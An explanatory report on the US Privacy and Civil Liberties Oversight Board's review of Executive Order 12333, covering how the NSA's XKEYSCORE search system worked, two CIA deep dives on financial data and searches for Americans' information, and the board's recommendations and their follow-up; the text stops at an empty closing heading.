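# The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's review of Executive Order 12333 and the NSA's XKEYSCORE

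## What is XKEYSCORE, and what did the board set out to review?

Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in December 1981, sets the general rules for US intelligence agencies. Most American surveillance of communications abroad takes place under it. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, and its analysts use a system called XKEYSCORE to search internet traffic, much of it collected under the order. Between 2014 and 2021, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small independent US agency, reviewed counterterrorism work under the order. It looked closely at XKEYSCORE and two activities of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). According to *PCLOB Releases Its (Very Redacted) XKEYSCORE Study* (Savage, 2024), the board completed its XKEYSCORE report in December 2020, and all of it was classified at the time.

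### The order

The order is a framework that creates no database and approves no particular wiretap. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, describes the order's three parts in *Executive Order 12333*. The first part, which is long, assigns duties to each agency. The second covers how agencies may conduct intelligence work and includes the ban on assassination. The third contains definitions and general provisions. Presidents have amended the order three times, most recently in July 2008.

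The part of the order that matters most for privacy concerns US persons, meaning American citizens, permanent residents, and US companies and associations. An agency may collect, keep or share information about them only under guidelines that the agency's head issues and the Attorney General approves. The order is too general to specify details such as how long the NSA may keep an American's e-mail. Those details are in the guidelines or in the agency directives beneath them.

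Many of the guidelines were old. The Defense Department procedures that covered the NSA when XKEYSCORE became public dated from December 1982, before the web existed. In August 2013 the board asked the agencies to update theirs. *PCLOB's New Work* (2015), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, noted that the board was still pressing the Treasury Department and the Drug Enforcement Administration that year to meet requirements Reagan had imposed.

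No court approves surveillance under the order, which is the main contrast with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Under that 1978 law, a special court approves individual targets or, under Section 702, reviews each year the government's rules for targeting foreigners abroad with the help of US companies. The order covers most of what FISA leaves out, and the line between them can look arbitrary. Jonathan Mayer, a lawyer and computer scientist whom emptywheel quotes, gives the example of a message with one end abroad that the NSA intercepts on American soil. The order applies if the message travels by radio, but FISA applies if it travels by wire.

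Since 2008, FISA has also generally required a court order before an agency targets an American overseas. But Mayer found a classified addition to Executive Order 12333, last revised in 2009, that appears to let the Attorney General approve intercepting a US person's communications for up to 90 days if there is probable cause to believe the person is an agent of a foreign power. He was not fully confident in this reading.

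In August 2013 Dianne Feinstein, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said her committee received fewer official reports on surveillance under the order than on surveillance under FISA. EPIC also quotes her as saying of the order, "I don't think privacy protections are built into it."

Executive Order 12333 concerns foreign intelligence, but it matters to Americans mostly because of incidental collection, in which an agency acquires the communications of someone who was not the target, such as an American who writes to a foreign target. Bulk collection, which gathers large amounts of data without first selecting a person or account, also brings in Americans' messages. According to EPIC, agencies could hold incidentally collected communications for five years. In July 2014 John Napier Tye, a former State Department official, wrote in the *Washington Post* that Americans should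 worry more about collection under the order than about the NSA's much-debated program for gathering domestic phone records. He based this partly on classified facts he could not publish.

### The board

Congress gave the board its present independent form in 2007. The president appoints its five members to six-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board's legal task is to review executive branch actions to protect the country from terrorism, and to ensure that the need for those actions is balanced against privacy and civil liberties. A surveillance program aimed only at foreign trade negotiators, for example, would therefore fall outside its authority.

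Within those limits, the law gives board members, who hold security clearances, access to agency staff and records, including classified ones. They must make their reports public as far as the protection of classified information allows. The board can recommend that the NSA change a practice but cannot require it to. It also cannot declassify the NSA's secrets on its own authority, so the NSA has a large say in how much of the review the public can read.

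By the summer of 2014 the board had published two long reports, one on the phone-records program and one on Section 702. Both programs were based on a statute and overseen by a court, unlike surveillance under Executive Order 12333.

### How XKEYSCORE worked

The public learned of XKEYSCORE on July 31, 2013, when the *Guardian* published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Satter (2013), in *Leaked docs give new insight into NSA's searches*, reported for the Associated Press that the documents described a tool that could monitor "nearly everything a typical user does on the Internet," a phrase that did much to shape the system's reputation. In July 2015, the news site The Intercept published a much larger set of 48 classified documents. The newest of these date from 2013 and many are from 2008 and 2009, so what follows describes the system as it was then. Many are also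 training slides written to persuade analysts to use the tool, and they may overstate what it could do.

The Week's *What's XKEYSCORE?* describes XKEYSCORE as a set of interfaces, databases, servers and software for searching data the NSA has already collected by other means. The system also increased how much data the NSA kept. According to a slide in the NSA's *X-KEYSCORE as a SIGDEV tool* (2009; SIGDEV is signals development, the search for new targets), collection sites typically forwarded less than 5 percent of the internet data they processed to PINWALE, a longer-term database. The sites used to discard the rest, but with XKEYSCORE they held it for a few days so that analysts could search it.

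Marquis-Boire, Greenwald and Lee (2015), in *XKEYSCORE*, name the fibre-optic cables that carry the world's internet traffic as a main source of the system's data. Savage lists bulk collection abroad and messages between foreigners that happen to cross the US network. Not all of the data was collected under Executive Order 12333. One leaked document suggests that FISA warrants authorized the collection of all traffic from at least some American web forums. Marquis-Boire, Greenwald and Lee count about 150 sites in 2008, and the NSA's *XKEYSCORE* (2008) puts the number of servers at over 500 on one slide and over 700 on another.

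Each site kept a "rolling buffer", the slides' term for storage in which new data replaces the oldest. The aim in 2009 was to hold full content for three to five days and metadata, such as the addresses and times of communications, for 30 days. Marquis-Boire and colleagues give 30 to 45 days for metadata. Some sites took in more than 20 terabytes a day and could store only 24 hours' worth. At others, law or policy shortened the storage time or ruled out storage. An analyst who found something interesting could copy it to another database before it expired.

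Nobody can read through a store like that, so the system labels traffic as it arrives. According to a companion article on the system's inner workings (The Intercept, 2015), every stream of traffic gets at most one "appID", which identifies the type of application, and any number of "fingerprints", which mark particular content. A message sent through Gmail might carry the appID "mail/webmail/gmail" and also a fingerprint for a form of encryption. Fingerprints are small rules that look for a pattern in the data. They are written in a special programming language, though analysts could use the general-purpose language C++ for harder patterns. By 2010 there were almost 10,000 appIDs and fingerprints. Separate software called plug-ins extracts every e-mail address, phone number and file name and puts them into tables.

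A query is a search of data already collected. An XKEYSCORE query searched the tables of metadata, and each result linked back to the original content. An analyst could send one query to every site at once. The NSA's *The Unofficial XKEYSCORE User Guide* (2015) explains how to search by username, internet address or device address, and has a section on choosing the right query. A consultant at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton wrote the guide, and The Intercept later published it.

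An older kind of system starts from a known e-mail address or phone number, which the NSA calls a strong selector, and keeps only what matches. XKEYSCORE let analysts start from unusual behavior and work back to a name or an account. NSA slides from 2008 suggest looking for people whose language is out of place for their region, people who use encryption, or people "searching the web for suspicious stuff." This method cannot work on data already filtered by name, so it depends on keeping everybody's traffic for a while. The same slides credit the system with intelligence behind the capture of over 300 terrorists. They give a few examples from Iraq but don't explain how the agency arrived at the number.

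### One message, from cable to audit

An invented case makes the stages easier to follow. The mechanics come from the leaked documents, and the people are made up.

A US citizen in Chicago buys her brother a flight from Peshawar to Dubai on the Pakistani airline Airblue. She forwards him the ticket from her Yahoo account and attaches a Word file of family phone numbers. Neither is a surveillance target. The message crosses a cable outside the United States, where an NSA collection system is copying everything that passes. Because the interception happens abroad and the woman isn't a target, Executive Order 12333 and its guidelines govern it, and no judge reviews it. If the NSA had taken the message from a cable in New Jersey, FISA would have applied.

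The servers at the site then take the message apart. One plug-in logs the internet addresses at both ends. Another records every e-mail address, including any inside the Word file, and others record the file's name and author. A real fingerprint called "travel/airblue" tags the ticket. All this happens automatically, to both the sister's and the brother's details. A legal or policy limit on storage could apply at this stage. A kind of human check could also apply, because new fingerprints went through an approval process, though Schneier (2015), in *More about the NSA's XKEYSCORE*, guessed that its purpose was to protect the system from overload.

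Two days later an analyst is looking for an unknown courier who flies between Peshawar and Dubai. She asks for traffic with the Airblue fingerprint and an internet address in Pakistan, sets a start and stop date, and fills in the "Justification" box shown on a search form in the NSA's 2009 slides. USSID 18, an NSA directive, sets the agency's rules for handling US persons' communications, and analysts learned in training to write queries that would not return them. The NSA's training material gives a search for all iPhone users as an example of a violation, because it would inevitably return Americans' communications. The courier query is narrower and appears to target a foreigner, so it would probably be acceptable. Nobody had to approve it first. Schneier found an approval process for standing queries, which run automatically at set times, but none for individual ones.

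One of the search results is the message from Chicago. The analyst opens it and reads an American's private e-mail, along with her family's phone numbers, although the analyst wasn't looking for an American. The guidelines now govern what the analyst may do with the message. She can let it expire with the buffer within days or copy it to PINWALE, where it can last for years, so this is one of the more important decisions in the process. If she writes a report and wants to name the sister, rules on sharing also apply.

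The last step is the audit. The system logs the query, and an auditor may review it afterwards. If the analyst had searched for the sister's own address without authority, the auditor could report a questionable intelligence activity, the official category for conduct that there is reason to believe broke a law, order or policy. Such a report is not a finding that a violation occurred. In this example, though, the auditor would see a reasonable query with a reasonable justification and move on. A log of searches is good for catching improper searches but much less useful for finding out how many Americans' messages proper searches return.

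Sources disagree about how well the audits worked. Kurt Opsahl, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, concluded from the documents that the system relied on checking queries afterwards and did not block bad ones, so an analyst could "at least in the short term" get information she should not have. Snowden claimed that most auditors were the analysts' friends from the same office. The NSA told Marquis-Boire and colleagues that its work was subject to "multiple layers of stringent internal and external oversight." Opsahl's conclusion is the best supported of the three because it rests on the NSA's own screens and training slides. The Intercept also found that system administrators could apparently search the databases directly, outside the audit trail, and seemed to share a single login.

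### The design of the review

In July 2014, within days of Tye's article, the board announced that it would examine counterterrorism activities under the order. It adopted a project description on April 8, 2015, by a vote of 4–1, with Rachel Brand opposed. The board planned to write a general account for the public of how the order works, along with detailed studies of particular activities, which it called "deep dives."

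As emptywheel reported at the time, the board meant to choose two activities, from the CIA and the NSA, that met at least one of four criteria:

- bulk collection with a significant chance of acquiring information about US persons
- use of incidentally collected information about US persons
- targeting of US persons
- collection inside the United States or from US companies

The blog took the last two criteria as a sign that the agencies were already doing such things on a scale that worried the board. That is possible, since the board had by then spent months learning about the agencies' work, but a list of criteria is weak evidence that an existing activity met each one. XKEYSCORE clearly fits the first two.

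The board chose three activities, two at the CIA and one at the NSA. Its semi-annual report, which emptywheel quotes, dates the vote to examine one NSA activity to just after the end of September 2015, although The Markup, a technology news site, later wrote as if XKEYSCORE had been part of the plan from 2014. XKEYSCORE was a slightly awkward choice for a board confined to counterterrorism, because it served every kind of foreign intelligence. NSA analysts had used it to obtain the talking points of Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, before he met President Obama.

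The board asked for outside views and received 41 public comments. Commenters could discuss the order and the Snowden documents but had no way to see the current state of the programs, so the board depended on the agencies for that information. The NSA briefed the board several times in 2015 and 2016, and board staff followed up with questions and requests for documents.

The work then slowed. Congress had barred the board from reviewing covert action, meaning secret US operations to influence events abroad. The ban did not directly affect the three deep dives, but emptywheel's *With Upcoming David Medine Departure, Will PCLOB Slip Back into Meaninglessness?* described it as one of several signs that Congress was weakening the board. Medine, the chairman, left in July 2016. In 2017 the board fell below the three members it needs for a quorum, so it could not vote to issue a report until it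 regained one in late 2018.

By then the board's information about XKEYSCORE was two to three years old, and several of the people who had designed the review had left. The NSA briefed the board again in 2019. The new members finished the XKEYSCORE report in December 2020, more than six years after the first announcement.

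## What did the board publish about the order and the two CIA activities?

The board published one short, general report of its own in April 2021. Most of what the public knows about the two CIA reviews comes from redacted documents that the CIA released in February 2022, after a think tank sued the board for records and two senators asked the CIA for them.

### The capstone report

On April 2, 2021, the board released its unclassified report on Executive Order 12333, known as the capstone report. It has three parts and covers XKEYSCORE in three paragraphs. *PCLOB Releases Public Report on Executive Order 12333* (Schulz, 2021) gives its length as 26 pages and describes it as the culmination of six years of research.

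The board wrote in general terms about how agencies work under the order, noting that some had kept using guidelines from the 1980s. It said that agencies need to update the rules and legal analyses for each activity as technology changes, and should regularly check whether the activity is still valuable. Few people would disagree with this, but a reader without the classified reports could not tell which agency had fallen short, or how badly.

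That was the main complaint when the report came out. EPIC's *Privacy Oversight Board Releases Report on EO 12333* (2021) pointed to the lack of specifics about the programs and the board's advice. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, found that the board had neither disclosed nor assessed anything new. Two board members, Ed Felten and Travis LeBlanc, issued a joint statement explaining why they had voted for the report anyway and why the board had dropped its broader review. All three deep dives were still secret, so the capstone was the board's only public account of the review.

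### How the CIA documents came out

Two weeks before the capstone appeared, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sued the board under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the complaint (Cato Institute, 2021), Cato asked in April 2019 for any board reports on activities under the order. The board had completed one deep dive by then and withheld all of it. Cato appealed, and the board asked "the relevant agency" whether any part could be released. The agency answered in September 2019 that none could. Cato appealed again in November and got the same answer.

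A board spokesperson said that the deep dive "is and will very likely remain classified," and that the intelligence agencies decide what is classified (Herchenroeder, 2020, *PCLOB Declines to Release Report on Surveillance-Related Order*). Patrick Eddington, a Cato researcher and former CIA employee, objected that the board was letting the body it audits decide what the public may read. The spokesperson was right about the law, but Eddington identified a real weakness in the arrangement.

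The agency's answer also looks doubtful in hindsight. The only deep dive finished by 2019 was about the CIA, so the unnamed agency was almost certainly the CIA. In February 2022 the CIA released all 71 pages of that report, heavily redacted but with many passages intact. Some of the intact paragraphs are marked "unclassified", including a description of the board's legal duties. The agency had also cited an exemption for internal deliberations, which can cover unclassified text, but it is hard to see how that would apply to a summary of a public statute.

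The CIA credits the release to Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich, two Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee. In a letter to the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA director on April 13, 2021, Wyden and Heinrich (2021) asked for a fast declassification review of the second CIA deep dive and a review of the board's two other reports under the order. According to CIA's *Declassification of Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Executive Order 12333 Reviews* (2022), the director then ordered officials to release as much of the CIA material as they could while protecting sources and methods. The documents came out on February 10, 2022, but the XKEYSCORE report was not released until 2024.

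### Deep Dive I: financial data and the Islamic State

On January 3, 2017, the board unanimously adopted its report on financial data that the CIA collected abroad under the order and used against the Islamic State in Iraq and the Levant (ISIL). Such data can show how money reaches a terrorist group and who is connected to whom, but it can also reveal a lot about people who have nothing to do with terrorism.

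In the declassified text, the board describes how the data moved through the CIA. A unit whose name the agency blacked out looked for foreign sources of records that could fill a gap in intelligence. Other parts of the CIA usually collected the records. Most of the collections were structured data, meaning records that fit a common format, such as rows in a table. The rest were e-mails, spreadsheets and other documents. The CIA aimed at foreign targets but assumed that Americans' records would be mixed in, and it did not try to estimate beforehand how many.

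Software filters searched the structured data for details that seemed to identify a US person and masked them, so analysts saw only the word "Restricted" in that field. The CIA kept the masked details, and analysts who needed them could request unmasking through an online tool. The CIA's inspector general judged the filters effective. The filters did not work on the e-mails and other documents, so the unit left Americans' details visible there and let fewer people search those documents.

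The CIA's Attorney General-approved guidelines, which dated from 1982, help explain the capstone's remark about old guidelines. They did not explicitly cover Americans' information that the CIA picked up during bulk collection abroad, and they contained nothing about queries meant to return it. They were also inconsistent about what it means to retain information. An appendix defined retention as keeping information so that someone could retrieve it by a person's name, but one rule allowed the CIA to "retain" information on the condition that nobody could retrieve it that way.

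A later internal policy filled some of the gaps and created new confusion. It defined "minimizing" data as permanently deleting identifying details that the CIA had no authority to keep. The unit also used the word for masking or segregating those details, though a later analyst can still ask for masked details. The unit did not regularly delete financial data, reasoning that a record one analyst finds useless might help another.

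The board also found that the CIA did not systematically assess whether and how its financial data helped fight ISIL. CIA staff described some successes, but the board did not examine the files behind them. The CIA reviewed the value of particular sources case by case, but without an overall assessment it had little basis for deciding how long the data was worth keeping.

The board made six recommendations to the CIA:

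1. Issue guidance on the "reasonable steps" that staff should take to limit the collection of US persons' information.
2. Put the existing standards for queries designed to return such information into formal written policy.
3. Evaluate periodically how long to keep financial data that nobody has yet reviewed.
4. Develop a systematic way to set retention periods according to the value of each data set.
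5. Reconcile the overlapping policies and define their key terms in writing.
6. Give staff more training in the rules and how they fit together.

The recommendations are mild, partly because the CIA was about to replace the 1982 guidelines. The board worked from a draft of the new ones and expected them to fix many of the problems. The CIA already applied fixed time limits to some of its unreviewed financial data, but it read the 1982 guidelines as letting it keep masked data indefinitely. The new guidelines limit how long the CIA can keep any unreviewed data. The limit is five years for the most sensitive kinds, such as data likely to contain a lot of identifying information about Americans, and 25 years for the rest. Masking could still move a financial data set from the five-year group to the 25-year group.

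Two members, Patricia Wald and Jim Dempsey, supported the recommendations but wanted more. In a joint statement at the end of the report, they asked the CIA to have staff record why they wanted a data set, whether a smaller part would do, and why it was worth keeping. Anyone searching for a US person's information would also have to write down the reason. If the reason was to obtain foreign intelligence, the analyst would have to explain why that person's details were likely to produce it. Wald and Dempsey thought none of this would be unduly burdensome. The records would also have given auditors something to check, since the unit had no routine way of checking compliance after a collection was complete.

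The number of Americans the activity affected is still unknown. Eddington said in The Hill's *Late-night reports suggest CIA collecting more data on Americans* that a blacked-out figure for yearly unmasking requests seemed to be several digits long, which suggested thousands or tens of thousands of requests. He doubted that so many people in the United States were funding ISIL. The length of a redaction is weak evidence, though, and one person could be the subject of several requests. The CIA also told the board that it used the same procedures for work unrelated to ISIL, so the figure may cover more than this activity.

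The CIA was slow to act on the advice. In questions and answers it prepared for the February 2022 release, the CIA said its privacy office was working to ensure that the recommendations from both deep dives were "fully considered and, as appropriate, implemented." The recommendations on financial data were five years old by then. The CIA pointed out that its new guidelines had not been in effect when the board finished the report, but said the recommendations were still "pertinent."

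### Deep Dive II: searches for Americans' information

The public knows far less about the other CIA activity. The board never issued a report on it. According to the CIA, the board's executive director closed the review by sending the agency two documents written by staff. The CIA released a redacted version of one, a list of six recommendations about two pages long, and withheld the other entirely. Even the type of data is classified. Surveillance experts who spoke to The Hill guessed that it was international phone records or data bought from brokers, but the release doesn't confirm either guess.

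One passage describes a pop-up box that appeared when an analyst entered a search using information that the system associated with a US person. The box displayed a reminder that such a search needed a foreign intelligence purpose, but the analyst did not have to write the purpose down. An auditor could learn that someone had searched for an American but would have to find out why in some other way, perhaps by asking the analyst months later. The board's staff expected reviews of such searches to be "challenging and time-consuming" and recommended a written justification that auditors could easily review.

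Wald and Dempsey had asked for the same thing for financial data in January 2017. The NSA's XKEYSCORE search form already had a box for a justification in 2009, so the idea was not new or technically difficult.

Requiring analysts to give a written reason might not stop many searches. The Brennan Center's *How the CIA Is Acting Outside the Law to Spy on Americans* (2022) points out that the CIA's rules require a search to relate to an authorized CIA activity, and that the CIA decides what qualifies. The order also defines foreign intelligence broadly enough to include information about any foreign person's activities, so an analyst could meet the standard with one sentence. Written reasons would mainly help auditors, who could compare them and notice an analyst who kept giving poor ones.

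Staff also recommended making that kind of auditing routine. They wanted the CIA's privacy officer to design a regular review of searches, possibly using samples because resources were limited, and to consider how often searches returned Americans' information. They suggested automated tools to help with auditing and compliance. They also recommended periodic "efficacy assessments" with the CIA's counterterrorism center to find out whether the activity was still providing value. The board had found a similar gap in the financial data work, and cases like these probably led to the capstone's general advice on checking value.

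Staff also found that the CIA had written no guidance on how its 2017 guidelines applied to this data and had no settled plan for data from before 2017. The Brennan Center took this to mean that the CIA had not yet implemented its rules on documenting searches. Staff wrote, a little more narrowly, that the CIA was "still in the process" of implementing the guidelines. But the pop-up suggests that the Brennan Center was right about the practical effect, since analysts were still searching without recording a reason.

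### The senators' charges and the CIA's defence

Wyden and Heinrich were more concerned about where the data came from. They wrote that the CIA "has secretly conducted its own bulk program" outside the laws Congress passed to limit collection of Americans' records, and without the oversight that comes with FISA. They also wrote that the CIA had withheld "the nature and full extent" of the collection even from the Senate Intelligence Committee until the board's material arrived in March 2021.

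An intelligence official disputed this in CNN's *Senators allege CIA collected data on Americans in warrantless searches*. The official said the deep dive was about the systems analysts use to search existing data, the data came from several agencies, and the committee had known about both the collection and the search tools. The published recommendations mostly fit the official's description of the review, because they are largely about searching and auditing, but they don't contradict the senators about the collection itself. In its questions and answers, the CIA confirmed that it collects some information in bulk, though it said it is not allowed to gather data "solely for the sake of doing so."

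Outsiders can't determine whether the committee knew. The Brennan Center sided with the senators because of the two sides' track records. Wyden and Heinrich sat on the committee, so they were in a good position to know what it had heard. But their phrase "full extent" is consistent with earlier, partial briefings, so both accounts could be true.

The CIA defended its work as legal, tracing its authority to collect intelligence to the National Security Act of 1947 and the president's constitutional powers. It described FISA as covering "important but relatively narrow areas." An unnamed source who had read the deep dive similarly told CNN that collection outside FISA is not illegal for that reason alone. This is correct, but it does not answer the senators' main objection, which was that Congress might renew and reform FISA in the belief that it was dealing with all such collection. In the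 parts of their letter that the CIA left visible, the senators did not accuse the agency of breaking the law.

The CIA also said that the guidelines it published in 2017 require collectors to take reasonable steps to gather only what they need. The board had been less sure of this in Deep Dive I, because the draft it read did not expressly require such steps. The draft limited collection to what was reasonably necessary and required staff to document any steps they took to narrow a bulk collection. The older policy did require reasonable steps, but CIA staff had told the board that picking out only certain records could be too dangerous for a human source. In such cases the CIA could take the larger set and still comply.

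After the release, *Wyden and Heinrich*, from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, repeated the senators' call for the CIA to disclose what kind of records it had collected and under what legal framework. The senators' original letter had also asked how many Americans' records the CIA held.

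## What did the board recommend on XKEYSCORE, and was it followed up?

The board made seven recommendations about XKEYSCORE. The public record shows that the NSA adopted one of them, on training. New rules that took effect in January 2021 cover parts of several others, though officials had probably agreed on the text before the board finished its report. The board's staff later assessed the NSA's progress, but that assessment was still classified when they published their other findings in 2022.

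### The redacted report

The board's *Report on certain NSA uses of XKeyscore for counterterrorism purposes* (2020) is about 99 pages long and, as its title suggests, covers only some counterterrorism uses of XKEYSCORE. According to the capstone report, quoted in emptywheel's *The Republican PCLOB Cover Up of NSA's XKEYSCORE Use Is More Troubling* (2021), the NSA's briefings began in May 2015.

In March 2021 the board sent the classified report to the White House, the Director of National Intelligence's office and Congress, according to FedScoop's *NSA not sharing information on controversial surveillance system, whistleblower alleges*. The board published a redacted version on February 12, 2024, after a 2021 declassification request. The document is marked for declassification on December 31, 2046, so some of the redacted passages could stay secret until then.

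Savage, who had covered the system for the *New York Times*, found the release so heavily redacted that it contained nothing newsworthy beyond what LeBlanc had made public in 2021. The subjects of the board's recommendations are public, but most of the evidence behind them is blacked out, so readers have to infer what had gone wrong.

### The seven recommendations

The recommendations deal with:

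1. the legal analysis of XKEYSCORE
2. the classified annex to the Defense Department's procedures, and the NSA's own guidance
3. notice of changes
4. the involvement of the NSA's lawyers and privacy office
5. training
6. the sharing of audit methods
7. reports on non-compliant queries

Each recommendation suggests a gap, but not how serious it was. The hypothetical search for a courier, which turned up a Chicago woman's e-mail to her brother, helps show where each would apply.

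The board asked for all of the NSA's earlier legal analyses of XKEYSCORE and received a single 13-page memo from 2016, so either the legal work or the NSA's record of it was thin. In the Chicago case, a full analysis would have to explain why the NSA may copy, label and store an American's e-mail before anyone has a reason to search for it. An NSA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's lawyers regularly review its programs, but did not say whether they had written anything new about XKEYSCORE.

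The annex and the guidance apply later, when an analyst decides what to search for and what to do with the results. They set limits on searching for Americans, keeping their messages and naming them in reports. The problem here was probably the annex's age, since the version then in force dated from 1988.

Notice of changes matters because XKEYSCORE is easy to change. Adding a new label for sorting traffic changes what analysts can find, even without any new collection. Once somebody had written the Airblue fingerprint, a two-line query could pick the Chicago e-mail out of billions of messages. An overseer who studied the system in 2016 and heard nothing more would have had an outdated understanding of it by 2020.

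The advice about lawyers and the privacy office applies at the same early stage, when somebody proposes a new label or function. The existing approval process for new fingerprints, which Schneier thought was meant to prevent overload, would have been a natural place to add privacy reviewers. Lawyers could also help with unusual queries, but they could hardly review every query.

Training matters when an analyst fills in the search form. Apart from some searches aimed at Americans, queries don't appear to need prior approval, so the analyst's own judgement is usually the main safeguard. LeBlanc had complained, in FedScoop's paraphrase, that the NSA neither trained analysts on XKEYSCORE nor required them to be trained. The leaked documents seem to contradict the first claim, since many of them are training slides, so the real problem was probably that training wasn't required. FedScoop reports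 that the NSA adopted the training recommendation, but gives no details of what the training covers or who has to take it. The recommendation was one of the easier ones to accept, since it didn't require changes to the system or the data.

The last two recommendations apply after the search. If offices check queries in different ways, sharing audit methods would let them learn which ones work better. For example, one auditor might read only the analyst's stated reason for the courier search, while another might also rerun the query to see how many Americans' messages it returned.

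Reports on non-compliant queries would let someone look for patterns. For example, 50 similar bad queries could point to a badly designed search form rather than one analyst's mistake. The reports' value depends on who receives them and what counts as a violation. The courier search broke no rule, so it would not be reported. Better training and audits would not have removed the Chicago e-mail from the data the analyst searched.

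### Tagging Americans' data

Two members, Felten, a computer scientist, and LeBlanc, wanted the board to go further. They proposed three extra recommendations, which included tagging and deprioritizing US persons' information in XKEYSCORE. These ideas would affect proper searches as well as improper ones.

XKEYSCORE already attached labels, or tags, to traffic by application and content, so a tag for US persons would be one more. In the Chicago case, the software might detect that the e-mail came from an American internet address or that the attached file contained American phone numbers. The analyst would then see a warning before opening the e-mail.

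Deprioritizing tagged messages means making them less prominent, for example by putting them at the bottom of the results. If the analyst found her courier in the first 20 messages, she might never open the one from Chicago. The CIA's masking of financial data went further in one way, because it hid identifying details until an analyst asked for them, while a ranking system would still let the analyst read everything.

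The bigger benefit might be for auditors. The system could count the tagged messages each query returned, which a log of searches doesn't show. Auditors could then pick out queries with unusually high counts, and the NSA could estimate incidental collection for the board.

Tagging has difficulties, however. Internet traffic isn't labeled with the user's nationality. An American student using a café's wifi in Peshawar looks foreign, and a Pakistani businessman whose connection runs through a server in Virginia looks American. The counts would be rough estimates and would miss many Americans abroad. A tag could also help an analyst who wanted to misuse the system find Americans, so the NSA would have to block or closely monitor searches for the tag. And sometimes the American's message is the important one, as it would be if the sister were sending the courier money, which is a good reason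 to rank such messages lower instead of deleting them.

Legal authority would probably not have been an obstacle. The rules that took effect in January 2021 include labelling information and limiting information about US persons among the ordinary ways of preparing data for analysts.

### The January 2021 rules

Those rules are an annex to the Department of Defense's *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2021). They cover signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals) that the NSA gathers under Executive Order 12333. They replaced an annex that the government had last significantly updated in May 1988, according to Kris's *The NSA's New SIGINT Annex* (2021). The NSA released a redacted copy of the new annex on January 13, 2021, a few weeks after the board finished its XKEYSCORE report.

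The new annex was probably not a response to the report. Attorney General William Barr and Defense Secretary Mark Esper approved it, and Esper must have done so before the board completed its work, because President Trump fired him on November 9, 2020. The board may still have influenced the text, since it had been pressing agencies to update their rules since 2013.

Under the annex, an analyst may search for a US person's communications only in certain circumstances, some of which are partly blacked out. They include cases where:

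- the person consents
- the person is already an approved target under FISA
- the NSA's director or a delegate approves the search to help an American held captive abroad, or for up to 72 hours because someone's life is in imminent danger
- the Attorney General approves it for up to 90 days, on probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power or because of certain serious threats

On paper, this is much stricter than the CIA's pop-up reminder. An NSA analyst could search for the Chicago woman's own address only in one of the listed circumstances. The test for the courier search is looser because that search isn't intended to retrieve an American's messages. If it is likely to return them anyway, the analyst must design it to leave out irrelevant ones "to the extent practicable under the circumstances."

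The annex also has a large exception for metadata. Analysts may map who has been in contact with whom, regardless of anyone's nationality or location, if they have a valid and documented purpose. XKEYSCORE extracts a great deal of metadata, so the exception could cover an important part of analysts' work with the system. The NSA has not publicly explained how it applies the exception to XKEYSCORE. The limits on searching also do not cover automatic labelling, since they apply only once software retrieves the contents of a message for a person to inspect.

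Several of the annex's provisions overlap with the board's other recommendations. Everyone with access to unreviewed signals intelligence must receive training. The NSA must record access and review queries where it reasonably can, using methods such as automated sampling and spot checks. It must consult its lawyers and privacy officials before approving those methods. It must also tell the Justice Department about any query that needed approval from the director or the Attorney General but didn't get it. Those reports go to lawyers and intelligence officials in the executive branch, and the annex doesn't require the NSA to send them to the board.

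It is less clear how much of this was new. Savage thought the annex was important but looked more like a housekeeping update than a major change. Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, called some of the changes major but saw nothing in the annex that abandoned the basic commitment to conducting intelligence work under law. He is well informed but close to the NSA, having sat on one of its advisory panels and consulted its officials about the accuracy of his paper.

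The annex therefore dealt with half of the board's second recommendation. The other half, on the NSA's own guidance, took longer. Kris noted that when the annex came out, USSID 18, the directive on handling Americans' communications, was still in its January 2011 version, although a revision was under way. That revision has probably been completed, because in a June 2023 policy the NSA (2023) cites USSID 18 under a title that begins "Protection of Civil Liberties and Privacy", whereas the 2011 version was called "Legal Compliance and U.S. Persons Minimization Procedures". The annex also requires more detailed internal policies on searching, keeping and sharing data. The NSA has not published any that deal specifically with XKEYSCORE.

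The NSA issued the June 2023 policy to carry out Executive Order 14086, in which President Biden set new safeguards for signals intelligence. Under the policy, staff must use targeted collection whenever practicable and may collect in bulk only when a validated intelligence priority makes it necessary. Less bulk collection would mean fewer irrelevant messages for analysts to search in XKEYSCORE. But the policy came from a separate process from the board's review, and the board's seven recommendations were mostly about what happens after collection.

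### The 2022 status report

The board's *Recommendations Assessment Report* (2022) covers the status, as of August 31, 2022, of every recommendation in three earlier reports, none of which was about XKEYSCORE. Those reports dealt with the phone-records program, Section 702 and a 2014 presidential directive on signals intelligence. Of their 26 recommendations, staff counted 18 as implemented, five as partly implemented and three as in progress.

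XKEYSCORE appears only in the introduction. According to a footnote, the assessments of the XKEYSCORE report and the CIA financial data report "remain classified". The board planned to send Congress a classified annex on them soon, then work with the intelligence agencies on what it could make public. PCLOB's list of publications, *Oversight Reports*, shows no public version of either assessment.

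There may have been a good reason for this in 2022, when the XKEYSCORE report was still classified. The case for it is weaker now that the subjects of the recommendations are public. Disclosing that a recommendation on training was implemented, for example, seems unlikely to help a foreign target avoid surveillance.

We can't infer much about XKEYSCORE from the good results on the other three reports. Two of those reports dealt with programs governed by a statute and overseen by a court, and all three sets of recommendations had been public for years, so Congress and advocacy groups could press for action. Even then, progress could be slow. In 2014 the board asked the NSA to require a fuller written explanation of why each Section 702 target was likely to yield foreign intelligence, because analysts typically wrote one brief sentence. Eight years later, staff rated that recommendation partly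 implemented.

Staff also marked a 2014 recommendation as implemented. It said the scope of surveillance authorities affecting Americans should be public. Staff cited, among other things, the release of agencies' guidelines under Executive Order 12333, and encouraged the agencies to go further. Their assessment is fair for the general rules, but the public still can't tell how the NSA applies those rules within XKEYSCORE.

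### The board since 2025

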